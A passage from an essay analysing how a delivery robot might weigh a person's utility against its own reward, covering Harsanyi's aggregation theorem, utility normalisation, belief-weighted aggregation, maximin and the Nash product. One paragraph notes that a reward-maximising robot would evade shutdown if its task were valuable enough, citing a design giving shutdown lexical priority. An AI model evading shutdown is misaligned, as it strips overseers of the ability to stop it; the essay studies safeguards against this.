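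None of this transfers well to a delivery robot. The robot and the person share no psychology, and no robot behaviour is accepted as a sign of a particular amount of satisfaction. Engineers also choose the unit of the robot's reward. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy for a program that maximises only its own reward, so they can pick whatever scale makes training run smoothly. The scale affects the best policy only when somebody adds a term for a human's utility. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, whose agents weighed other parties' rewards, worried about mismatched scales for this reason.

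List also distinguishes cases where an answer exists but the evidence cannot settle it from cases where there is no answer to find. An answer arguably exists when two people are compared, but probably not when a person is compared with the robot, unless the robot has preferences or welfare that somebody could measure.

One could instead measure both utilities against something external, such as money or time. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines utilities as comparable when some change raises everyone's utility by the same amount, wherever they start from. If each extra dollar raises two shoppers' utilities by exactly 1, both utilities are measured in dollars. In the corridor, if each second of delay always lowered the robot's utility by one fixed amount and the person's by another, the designer could rescale both utilities so that a second of delay lowered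 each by one point.

This gives "one point" the same definition on both sides, but it does not show that a second matters equally to both. Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat two scales as sharing a unit, and they make no claim about what anybody feels. Several units may pass their test, such as seconds of delay or metres of detour, and each can lead to a different sum, so the planner has to choose between them on other grounds. If at some point no possible change would please both parties, nothing can serve as their common unit.

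### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), Harsanyi gave an argument for weighted sums that does not start from a common unit. It has three premises:

- Each party's ranking of gambles, from worse to better for that party, obeys expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, from worse to better all things considered, obeys it too.
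- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.

It follows that the overall ranking is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with two people and some fruit, and their proof also works with the corridor's figures. Write V(m, h) for the overall value of an outcome worth m to the machine and h to the person, and set V(0, 0) = 0. Holding the door is worth V(2, 3). Now compare two coin tosses:

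- Heads gives (2, 3) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (2, 0) and tails gives (0, 3).

In both, the machine has an even chance of 2 or 0, and the person has an even chance of 3 or 0. Neither party has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. The overall ranking obeys expected utility theory, so their expected values must match, and therefore

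V(2, 3) = V(2, 0) + V(0, 3).

The value of the outcome has split into a part for each party. The remaining step is to show that each part is proportional to that party's utility. For the machine, a certain 2 is exactly as good as a 20% chance of 10 and an 80% chance of 0. If the person stays at 0 throughout, which of these happens does not affect her, so the certain 2 and the gamble are also equally good overall. Hence V(2, 0) is a fifth of V(10, 0). The same reasoning works for any other utility, so V(m, 0) is always m multiplied by a constant, w_M. It also gives a constant w_H for the person, so V(2, 3) = 2w_M + 3w_H.

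The proof assumes outcomes such as (2, 0), which the corridor does not offer. Harsanyi relied on this assumption for decades and stated it only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think it harmless, since ethics can consider merely possible situations. Mathematicians have also proved versions without it, although more than one set of weights may then fit.

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the proof, w_M is a tenth of V(10, 0), which is how much better things are overall when the robot gets its 10 and nothing changes for the person. Somebody has to judge how large that improvement is. For a parcel robot, one might reject the Pareto principle, since it counts any gain to the robot alone as an improvement. But once the judgement is made, multiplying the machine's scores by ten reduces w_M to a tenth, so the ranking stays the same. The corridor robot went wrong because its designer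 fixed the weights first and then changed the scale without adjusting them.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted sum. His theorem can look like an argument for counting everyone equally because units are arbitrary and can always be chosen to make every weight 1. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk obtain real equality by adding the premise that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This premise is attractive when comparing two people, but applying it in the corridor would require explaining what it would be for a robot to have the welfare of someone who has just been knocked off her crutches.

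Harsanyi held that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they compared people's utilities, much as a rational gambler acts as if she assigned probabilities. The corridor robot fits this description because its weights commit it to a rate of exchange between utilities, whether or not that rate corresponds to anything.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

The numbers in Harsanyi's sum represent how a person ranks gambles, which reflects her attitude to risk as well as how good each outcome is for her. Amartya Sen and John Weymark therefore objected that the numbers need not measure welfare.

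The difference between utility and welfare can change what the robot does. Suppose a shove lowers the person's welfare by 3 points and a held door raises it by 3, but a gamble is worse for her than getting its average welfare for certain. Her utilities could then be −4 for the shove and 3 for the held door. At w_H = 1.2, the robot holds the door if its designer uses her utilities (5.6 against 5.2) but pushes past if the designer uses her welfare (6.4 against 5.6).

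Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why the difference between utility and welfare matters for ethics. A world where two people have 5 units of welfare each has the same total welfare as one where the first has 10 and the second has none. But if utility is the square root of welfare, the equal world scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2. Adding up such utilities therefore gives priority to people who are badly off. This view is called prioritarianism, and it differs from the utilitarian sum of welfare that Harsanyi wanted to defend. On their account, he did establish that anyone who thinks risk to a person's welfare is bad in itself must also give priority to the worse off, and that anyone who is neutral about risk must be a utilitarian.

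One reply to Sen and Weymark is to defend neutrality about risk. Neutrality implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing it all is exactly as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend it indirectly. They argue that, given the premise about swapping welfare levels, the correct attitude to risk has to be the same for everyone, and that neutrality is the only attitude that neither favours nor avoids risk.

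Greaves replies that the dispute is a "semantic storm in a teacup". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk retell her analogy of boxes in a warehouse. We can see which of two boxes is bigger by trying them in the doorway, but "twice the size" could mean twice the length, area or volume. Greaves thinks "welfare" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People could say which life went better, but the word did not fix what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to define the size of an improvement by gambles, and did not confuse two quantities.

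A rival definition comes from Franz Alt, who in the 1930s built a utility scale from judgements about changes, such as whether going from a shove to a wait is a bigger improvement than going from a wait to a held door. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves that Alt's scale and the gambling scale coincide under the axioms of its versions of the theorem. If those axioms are true, either scale could be used to estimate the other. But the result may equally be a sign that one of the axioms is too strong.

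Caradonna and Raines defend Harsanyi's scale in another way. They prove that, in a sufficiently varied group whose members all obey expected utility theory, the only scales that can share a unit are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, their normalised logarithms, and simple combinations of the two. A group of one robot and one person is hardly varied enough for this result to apply.

Greaves may well be right about the word, but a designer still has to choose a measure, and at w_H = 1.2 whether the robot shoves someone depends on that choice. There is less to dispute about the machine's utility. If a robot is built to maximise expected reward, its reward is its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility by construction, but this implies nothing about its welfare.

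### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's parties face gambles with agreed probabilities. Real parties often disagree about what will happen, and then the Pareto principle becomes much less attractive.

Suppose a light in the corridor is about to turn red or green. Under a proposed rule, the robot pushes past on red and holds the door on green. The machine's model gives red a 90% chance, while the person gives green a 90% chance. By the machine's estimate, the rule is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 to the machine, compared with 4 for waiting. By the person's estimate, it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.3 to her, compared with 0 for waiting. Both prefer the rule to waiting, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the light. If the machine's estimate is correct, the rule is worth −3.3 to her.

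Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that when parties differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, no overall ranking that follows expected utility theory can respect all their unanimous preferences unless it adopts one party's outlook. Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont later concluded that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the facts deserve less deference.

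Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell took the opposite course in 2017. They asked what a machine serving two people would do if it respected every agreement between them, each judged by that person's own beliefs. They proved that such a machine must multiply each person's weight by the probability that she had given to what the machine has since observed. Applied to the corridor with w_H = 2, this gives the following scores once the light has changed:

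| Light | Effective w_H | Push past | Wait | Hold the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.22 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Green | 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 | −62 | 4 | 56 |

On red, the person's weight falls to a ninth of its starting value, and the robot pushes past. On green, her weight rises ninefold. Over a long series of observations, whoever predicts better gains increasing influence. Each party would have accepted this at the start, since each expected to be right. But the person's weight now depends on how well she has predicted, so someone with poor information about robots could lose nearly all her protection.

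Averaging the beliefs first avoids this. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) concerns a rule that averages the parties' probabilities and then adds up their utilities. At the averaged probability of 50%, the light rule is worth −0.5 to the person, so its apparent benefit to her disappears. The averaging rule must also put the utilities on one scale before adding them, which it does by making each party's scores run from 0 to 1.

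### Making every scale run from 0 to 1

Under this normalisation, each party's worst option scores 0, its best scores 1, and its other options fall proportionally between them. Multiplying the machine's original scores by ten then has no effect. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a related reason for normalising, which is that no party can outweigh the others by reporting enormous utilities.

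In the corridor example, rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 turns the machine's values of 10, 4 and 2 into 1, 0.25 and 0, and the person's values of −4, 0 and 3 into 0, 0.57 and 1. With equal weights, pushing past her and holding the door for her both score 1, so the method gives no basis for preferring either.

An option that nobody would choose can break the tie. Suppose the robot could also crash through the door, which would be worth −10 to the robot and −20 to the person. If the crash hurt her less, it might be worth −10 to each of them.

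| Options available | Push past | Wait | Hold the door | Equivalent w_H on the original scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| With a crash worth (−10, −20) | 1.70 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 20/23 ≈ 0.87 |
| With a crash worth (−10, −10) | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 20/13 ≈ 1.54 |

The crash scores 0 in both cases, but pushing past wins in the first and holding the door wins in the second. The last column shows why. Normalising with equal weights is equivalent to setting w_H to the machine's range divided by the person's range. A crash that would injure her badly widens her range, which lowers w_H and makes a shove count for less.

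The economist Kenneth Arrow called this method "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding options can reverse its results. A change in how strongly someone feels about an option can also reverse them. In an example from *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), one party scores three options at 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them at 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option wins by 1.33 to 1. If the first party's score for the second option rises from 0 to 1/2, the second option wins by 1.5 to 1.33, even though both parties still rank those two options as before.

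In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) fix part of this problem by measuring each party's range only over Pareto-efficient options, where no other option is better for one party and no worse for the other. This excludes both crashes, because every original option is better for both parties. The ranges stay at 8 and 7, and the tie remains.

Their repair does not remove options that are terrible for the person but good for the robot. Suppose running her down would save so much time that it was worth 12 to the robot and −20 to her. That option is Pareto-efficient, since nothing else gives the robot as much. The robot's range becomes 10 and hers becomes 23. Pushing past her now scores about 1.50, waiting 1.07, and both holding the door and running her down score 1. The robot therefore pushes past her because a far worse option was available.

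To escape this, one can normalise over everything a party could ever want or fear instead of over the options at hand. Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that this is the only possible comparison if welfare is only getting what you prefer. Any two people at the bottom of their rankings must then be equally badly off, because none of their preferences are satisfied, and any two at the top must be equally well off, because all of them are. But under this rule, a person who can imagine greater bliss counts as worse off than her neighbour in the same circumstances. Hausman took such results as a reason to reject the preference theory of welfare. Weintraub, in a critical note on Hausman's paper, disputes that the theory commits anyone to the rule.

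The rule looks even stranger when applied to a robot. If the robot's reward function covers only parcels, from lost to delivered early, the rule treats the difference between a lost parcel and an early one as equal to the difference between the worst and best lives the person can conceive of. If the rewards have no upper or lower limit, the rule cannot be applied.

### What a weight can tell us

Caradonna and Raines show that adding Harsanyi's utilities and adding 0-to-1 scores are both ways of summing comparable utilities, in different units. A designer who normalises is therefore still choosing a rate of exchange between the parties, but by formula. In the corridor, the rate this formula gives is affected by crashes that will never happen.

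A weight has a definite meaning once someone defines what one point of each utility represents. If both utilities are measured in dollars, a driver at 45° values another person's dollar as much as her own. Without such a definition, even the courtesy weight of 98,900 that researchers learned from driving data is not evidence of extraordinary courtesy.

It is more informative to describe the robot's trade-offs in ordinary terms. Suppose each of the machine's original points represents five seconds of delivery time. At w_H = 2, the 7 points a person gains from having a door held instead of being shoved are worth 14 machine points, so the robot would accept a delay of up to seventy seconds to hold the door. After the engineer multiplies the machine's scores by ten, a robot with the same weight would accept a delay of only seven seconds.

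## Whether maximising the sum respects the human

Suppose a designer has found units and weights that she is willing to defend. She might then argue that a machine that maximises the weighted sum automatically respects the human:

1. The human's utility has a positive weight.
2. So the machine lowers it only in return for a larger weighted gain.
3. A larger weighted gain justifies the loss.
4. So the machine respects the human.

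At w_H = 1, the corridor robot pushes past the person because, compared with waiting, it gains 6 points and she loses only 4. If the shove made her lose 7 points, the robot would hold the door instead.

But a positive weight can be tiny. At w_H = 0.01, the robot would shove her rather than wait, just to gain a twentieth of a point, and nobody would call that respect. The argument is plausible only for a robot with fair weights, such as one that counts her points equally with its own in a unit that makes them comparable. Such a robot is more or less a utilitarian. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that programs that maximise reward reason like act utilitarians, who judge each act by its total consequences, and that the classic objections to act utilitarianism apply to these programs too.

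### What a higher weight guarantees

The designer does have one real guarantee. If the machine alone chooses from a fixed list of options, raising w_H never lowers the human's utility. To prove this, fix w_M at 1. Suppose the machine picks option A at weight w, and option B at a higher weight w′. Then:

u_M(A) + w·u_H(A) ≥ u_M(B) + w·u_H(B)

u_M(B) + w′·u_H(B) ≥ u_M(A) + w′·u_H(A)

(w′ − w)·(u_H(B) − u_H(A)) ≥ 0

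The first two lines hold because each option scores best at its own weight. Adding them and cancelling the machine's utilities gives the last line. Since w′ is larger than w, the human must do at least as well under B as under A. In the corridor, the human gets −4 at every weight below 8/7 and 3 at every weight above it.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found this pattern in Craft World, the toy workshop where they tested their caring coefficients. In one experiment, two agents start in the same corner. Each has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave, but there is only one key. One agent, the learner, is trained by trial and error to maximise its own reward plus α₂ times the other's. The other agent follows a fixed routine. It takes the key if it can, then the hammer, then the wood, and if it still needs the key, it waits for the learner to return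 it. Each agent loses a point per step, and the other agent loses 100 points if it can never get the key.

| α₂ | What the learner does | Learner's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

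The researchers worked out the two thresholds by hand. The learner loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. The learner loses 8 points by letting the other agent go first and saves that agent 8, so waiting is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1.

A learner that values the other agent's points at a fiftieth of its own will therefore still return the key, because it gives up so little by doing so. Someone who watched it do this would learn very little about how it would behave when a favour required it to give up a lot.

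Above the higher threshold, the total stays at −58. One agent has to wait for the key and lose 8 points, but the total is the same whichever one waits. At α₂ = 1, the learner is indifferent between going first and going second. To decide who waits, a designer needs another criterion, such as which agent arrived first, which is in more of a hurry, or whether one of them is a person.

### When the human reacts

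The other agent in Craft World follows its routine regardless of what the learner does, but people adjust to the machines around them. The guarantee still holds for some kinds of adjustment. If the robot moves first and correctly predicts the person's response to each move, it is still choosing alone from a list of outcomes, so the proof applies.

The guarantee can fail when both parties choose at once, each anticipating the other. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither party could do better by changing only its own. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (Calderone and Oishi, 2024) studies how the equilibrium moves when two parties give weight to each other's costs. The parties choose numbers, such as positions or speeds, and their costs are quadratic functions of those numbers. As in the driving research, an angle sets how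 much weight each party gives to its own cost and to the other's.

In some of these games, the equilibrium stays within limits that Calderone and Oishi can calculate. In others, it goes to infinity at particular combinations of angles, even though both angles are between 0° and 90° and each party is trying to help the other. This can happen even when each party chooses only one number. Calderone and Oishi warn that agents could reach such combinations by accident while trying out different levels of cooperation.

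A small example shows that raising only the machine's weight can cause the same trouble. Suppose the person chooses a position h along the corridor and the robot chooses a position r, both in metres from the door. Her cost is

(h − r − 1)² + (r − 1)²

so she would like to be a metre further along than the robot, and would like the robot to be at the one-metre mark. The robot's own cost is

(r − 2h)² + h²

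so it does best when it is twice as far along as she is and she is at the door. She minimises her own cost, while the robot minimises its own cost plus w_H times hers. Solving for the equilibrium gives her a cost of 9/(w_H − 1)².

| w_H | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her cost in equilibrium | 9 | 36 | 900 | No equilibrium | 9 | 1 |

A robot that gives the human's cost half the weight of its own leaves her worse off than a robot that ignores her. She is better off than with the robot that ignores her only when w_H, the weight on her cost, is above 2.

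These preferences are strange, and the equilibrium is unstable when w_H is below 1. If the two parties adjusted their positions in turn, they would move further and further from it. The example is therefore a poor forecast of what would happen in a real corridor, but it shows that the three-line proof does not extend to equilibria in general.

With more parties, altruism can also make the total worse. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) reports a result by Caragiannis and colleagues about games in which players share resources, such as roads, whose cost to each user rises as more players use them. Every player minimises (1 − γ) times their own cost plus γ times the sum of everyone else's. The price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, is 5/2 for selfish players (γ = 0) and grows without limit as γ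 approaches 1.

Yet in symmetric load-balancing games, a simpler class, moderate altruism helps. The price of anarchy is 4/3 for selfish players, falls to 1 (the ideal) when the altruism weight γ is 1/2, and returns to 4/3 at γ = 0.7. So whether more altruism helps depends on both the game and the weight.

How people respond to a considerate robot can also depend on what they expect others to do. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player maximises their own payoff plus α times the other's. When players would lose more by being exploited than they would gain by exploiting, the same game can have one equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does. The game's payoffs and the players' accurate beliefs about how altruistic people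 are stay the same in both equilibria, but players expect cooperation in only one. A considerate robot could therefore meet with either response, and its designer could not tell which from w_H alone.

### Losses that nobody repays

Even when the machine chooses alone and its weights are fair, a larger gain may not justify the loss. Within one life it often does. People go to the dentist because some discomfort now spares them more pain later. If the person on crutches forced open a stiff door, hurting her arm (−4) to catch a train (+10), few would object to her adding the two numbers. At w_H = 1, the robot adds its 10 to her −4 in the same way, but she hurts her arm and gets none of the benefit.

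In 1971, John Rawls objected that utilitarians extend reasoning that suits one person to a whole society, and so do "not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in Chappell and Meissner (2023), *The Separateness of Persons Objection*). In 1974, Robert Nozick added that a person used for someone else's benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

Rawls concluded that the right principles are those everyone would agree to under fair conditions. Nozick argued instead for side-constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would result. A side-constraint against shoving would rule out pushing past, whatever the value of w_H, unless the person waived her right, as a boxer does on entering the ring. A robot that always waited would satisfy the constraint even if it never held the door, because Nozick's rights only forbid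 certain ways of treating people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that Rawls and Nozick dismiss utilitarianism too easily. A utilitarian doesn't have to imagine society as one large person. She can start from the claim that it is rational to minimise net costs, whoever bears them, and treat prudence as the special case where only one person is involved. To answer her, Rawls and Nozick have to hold that costs and benefits can be balanced only within a single life.

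If the robot's gain cannot outweigh the person's loss, the gain does not justify shoving her. Establishing a side-constraint requires the further claim that whoever shoves her wrongs her. The encyclopedia notes that Nozick makes both claims without clearly separating them.

Chappell and Meissner reply on behalf of utilitarians that most people already accept some uncompensated losses. They quote Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who observe that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need accepts imposing a cost on one person to benefit another. David Brink makes the same point about Rawls, whose own theory often requires such sacrifices from the wealthy. If losses always had to be compensated, everyone would have a veto over any policy that made them worse off.

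This reply works against a demand for compensation in every case, but it does less to show that this particular shove is acceptable. A tax usually comes with a law that applies to everyone in similar circumstances, and people can argue about it beforehand, whereas the person in the corridor meets a robot that has calculated that she should give way.

Another worry is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell sets out the objection that utilitarians see people as mere containers for happiness, so it does not matter which person has it. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has two poisoned people in front of her and only enough antidote for one. Because the total will be the same either way, she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They agree that something is wrong with Connie, but they think a utilitarian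 can value each person separately and feel torn between them, since being willing to weigh two things against each other does not make either replaceable. For example, an art lover might burn one painting to save five and still mourn the one she burned.

This seems a good defence of utilitarians, but it helps less with the corridor robot. At w_H = 8/7, pushing past and holding the door both score about 5.43, so whether the robot shoves the person depends on how the program breaks ties. Chappell and Meissner's answer relies on the agent's attitudes, but the weighted sum only ranks options. If regret distinguishes respecting someone from merely counting her, a designer would have to add regret, or something with the same function, separately.

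### Adding up small gains

Some critics accept trade-offs between people but object to adding many small gains together. In T. M. Scanlon's example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and will be in severe pain for an hour unless the station interrupts its broadcast of a football match. It seems right to help him however many people are watching. But a weighted sum with a fixed rate of exchange implies that, with enough viewers, it would be right to leave him there.

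Derek Parfit suggested that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, can therefore explain the case while still adding up benefits. Chappell and Meissner note that a large enough audience would still outweigh Jones, whatever finite extra weight he gets. They are inclined to distrust the intuition that we should help him however large the audience is, since people respond in much the same way to a million and a billion. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* objects that prioritarians also fail to take the distinction between persons seriously, partly because they give no special standing to the justification that a burden is for someone's own good.

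Parfit also argued against ignoring small gains. Suppose we choose to give one person an extra year of life rather than give everyone else an extra minute. A year is about half a million minutes. In a community of just over a million people, if we make this choice once for each person, everyone gains a year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained two years. So a rule that treats small gains as worthless can, over many decisions, leave everyone worse off.

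The argument is strongest when costs and benefits even out for each person over time. If robots occasionally shove everyone and everyone gets faster deliveries, each person might benefit overall. If the robots mostly shove people on crutches, who cannot get out of the way, the costs and benefits do not even out, and the complaint about uncompensated loss applies again. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, nevertheless rejects the claim that adding up benefits across people ignores their separateness.

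### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi also had a more direct argument, separate from his aggregation theorem, that adding up utilities treats everyone fairly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace it to his first publication, in 1953. He imagined an impartial observer who has to choose an option without knowing which of the parties she will turn out to be, and who gives herself an equal chance of being each of them. If she follows expected utility theory, she chooses the option with the highest average utility, which also has the highest equally weighted sum.

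In the corridor, pushing past gives her an expected utility of (10 − 4)/2 = 3, compared with 2.5 for holding the door and 2 for waiting, so she would want the robot to push past. Unequal weights correspond to unequal chances. At w_H = 2, she has a two-thirds chance of being the person and chooses to have the door held, as she does whenever that chance is above 8/15, or about 53%.

When both parties are people, this argument is a strong reply to Rawls and Nozick. Whoever gets shoved receives no compensation, but she would have accepted the rule before she knew which of the two she would be. The argument is much weaker when one party is a robot. The observer has to imagine a 50% chance of being a delivery robot, and if a delivery robot has no experiences, nobody enjoys the 10 points that led her to accept the rule. She would then do better to ignore that possibility and choose as the person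 would.

Rawls used a similar thought experiment, in which people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", but he denied that they should assume equal chances. He thought they would choose by maximin, making the worst position as good as possible. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* answers Buchak, who defends a version of the equal-chances assumption. It relies on Rawls's claim that the right principle for regulating something depends on what kind of thing it is. On that view, a principle that suits one gambler's choices may be wrong for a society of separate people, even if none of them knows who she is.

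### An option that no weights select

Waiting is Pareto-efficient in the corridor, because pushing past is worse for the person and holding the door is worse for the robot. It also seems the obvious way for a robot to leave someone alone. But as in the first corridor calculation, waiting doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any choice of positive weights.

To see why, suppose the robot pushes past with probability 1/4 and holds the door with probability 3/4. On average, this lottery gives the robot 10/4 + 6/4 = 4, the same as waiting, and gives the person −4/4 + 9/4 = 1.25, compared with 0 if the robot waits. The lottery therefore has a higher expected S than waiting at every positive w_H. Since its expected S is an average of the scores for pushing past and holding the door, at least one of those must also score higher than waiting. In general, an option can never have the highest sum if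 some lottery over other options is just as good for the robot and better for the person.

This is not necessarily a defect. If the person's figures are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, an expected utility above 0 means that she would herself choose the lottery over being left alone. By this measure, a robot that always waits deprives her of something she wants.

But the robot has not offered her the lottery. At w_H = 1, it pushes past her every time. Even a robot that did run the lottery would leave her at −4 a quarter of the time, and the fact that she had been likely to have the door held for her would be little comfort. If she has a claim not to be shoved without her agreement, asking her first matters in a way that none of the six utilities reflects. A designer who wants the robot to wait when it cannot ask needs a rule other than the weighted sum.

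### Rules that limit the trade

The table compares several such rules. The floor rule forbids the robot from leaving the person below her baseline of 0, then maximises S over the remaining options. "Human first" maximises her utility and uses the robot's only to break ties. The Nash product, John Nash's rule for bargaining, multiplies the two parties' gains over having no agreement.

| Rule | Push past | Wait | Hold the door | Robot's choice |
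|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, w_H = 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | Push past |
| Floor, then sum with w_H = 1 | Forbidden | 4 | 5 | Hold the door |
| Floor, then sum with w_H = 0.5 | Forbidden | 4 | 3.5 | Wait |
| Human first | −4 | 0 | 3 | Hold the door |
| Maximin | −4 | 0 | 2 | Hold the door |
| Nash product, no agreement = (0, 0) | Excluded | 0 | 6 | Hold the door |
| Nash product, no agreement = (4, 0) | Excluded | 0 | Excluded | Wait |

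All of them prevent the shove here, but each has a price.

With a floor, no gain can justify even a slight loss. The robot would still have to wait if it were carrying urgently needed insulin, even if pushing past were worth 1,000 to it and would only brush her sleeve, lowering her utility by 0.1. People can also disagree about the baseline.

A floor on her utility is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any movement by the robot has some chance of knocking into her, so a floor that applies to every possible outcome would rule out nearly all movement. A floor on her expected utility would allow the lottery, which gives her 1.25 on average and a one-in-four chance of a shove. The designer could instead limit the probability of a shove, but choosing that limit means deciding how much risk to her a faster delivery is worth, which is the sort of trade-off the floor was meant to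 avoid.

Putting the human first is a case of lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use it to design a robot that people can switch off. A robot with ordinary utilities will evade a shutdown if finishing its task is valuable enough. In their design, obeying the shutdown instruction takes lexical priority over the task, as if obedience had infinitely larger utility. Such utilities are called "non-Archimedean" because no multiple of the smaller value reaches the larger one. They violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that any bad outcome is worth risking for a gain if its probability is low enough.

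Benavoli and colleagues also want to let people say that two options are incomparable. The person in the corridor might reasonably say this about being shoved and getting a parcel on time. Someone who has to choose between incomparable options may answer differently on different days, and a robot that learns from her choices will treat her as irrational.

Lexical priority suits an instruction that the robot either obeys or disobeys, but it is much less suitable for a person's whole utility, which varies by degrees. A robot that always put the person's utility first would accept any delivery delay to raise it by a thousandth of a point. Two actions rarely give her exactly the same utility, so the delivery would hardly ever affect what the robot did. Giving priority only to not knocking her down would be more sensible, but then the smallest difference in the probability of a fall would override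 everything else.

Thomas Nagel, whom Chappell and Meissner quote, defends maximin by arguing that no result can satisfy everyone when interests conflict, but we can look for the one that is "least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable". Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared maximin with averaging in another experiment, in which an agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for others. The agent left the doll near most of the others when it was rewarded for their average prospects, but when it was rewarded for the worst case, it left the doll where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible.

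Maximin compares levels of utility, whereas a weighted sum needs only the differences between options. If the designer adds 100 to all of the person's scores, the weighted sum still picks the same option. Under maximin, however, the robot becomes the worst-off party whatever happens, so it should do what is best for itself and push past. Maximin would not protect a person with a good life from a robot with a low score.

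The rule is also extreme. Chappell and Meissner point out that, taken literally, it would favour giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth over preventing a nuclear war that would leave that person unharmed. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a critique of Rawls first published in 1975, Harsanyi (2014) likewise argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions.

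The Nash product avoids the problem of units, because multiplying the robot's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged. The result depends on what would happen without an agreement. If both parties would then get 0, the robot holds the door. If the robot would otherwise wait and get 4, holding the door is a loss for it, so no option benefits both parties and it waits. A party that can do well without an agreement therefore concedes less. This is reasonable in a wage negotiation, but it is an odd way to decide what a robot owes someone on crutches.

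Maximising the Nash product does not reliably prevent shoves either. If both parties get 0 without an agreement and the robot may randomise, the product is highest when the robot pushes past about 9% of the time and holds the door otherwise. The average utilities are then about 2.71 and 2.38, and their product is 6.45, compared with 6 for always holding the door.

In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study a condition related to the floor but stricter, which they call uplift. In their model, an algorithm narrows a long list to a few items, such as films or driving routes, and a person who sometimes misjudges her own preferences picks one. A system achieves uplift if people of every type do better on average than they would by choosing alone. In the corridor, holding the door would meet this standard, but waiting would not, because it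 leaves the person no better off.

Song and colleagues contrast uplift with maximising total welfare. Maximising the total never requires an algorithm to randomise, but achieving uplift sometimes does. Suppose two types of user are equally common. One tool changes their utilities by +4 and −1, and another by −1 and +3. Always using the first tool gives the highest total, 3, but makes the second type worse off. Tossing a coin to choose between the tools gives the types +1.5 and +1 on average, so both benefit, but the total falls to 2.5. As with the corridor lottery, they benefit only on average, because on each toss one type does worse than it would have done alone.

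## When the machine's utility stands for an owner or a company

All of these rules take the robot's 10 points as given. Whether a gain of that size could justify a shove also depends on who receives it, which the weighted sum does not specify.

### Who receives the robot's points

Pushing past gives the robot 6 more points than waiting does, and the person on crutches 4 fewer. If each of the robot's points still represents five seconds of delivery time, the parcel arrives thirty seconds sooner. Leaving aside the possibility that the robot has its own welfare, u_M could measure several things.

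| What u_M measures | What 6 more points amount to | What the robot sets her loss against |
|---|---|---|
| A task score | A higher figure in the robot's log | Possibly nothing that matters to anyone |
| The recipient's waiting time | A parcel thirty seconds sooner | One person's convenience |
| The company's revenue | Six cents, at a cent a point | Money for owners, staff or customers |

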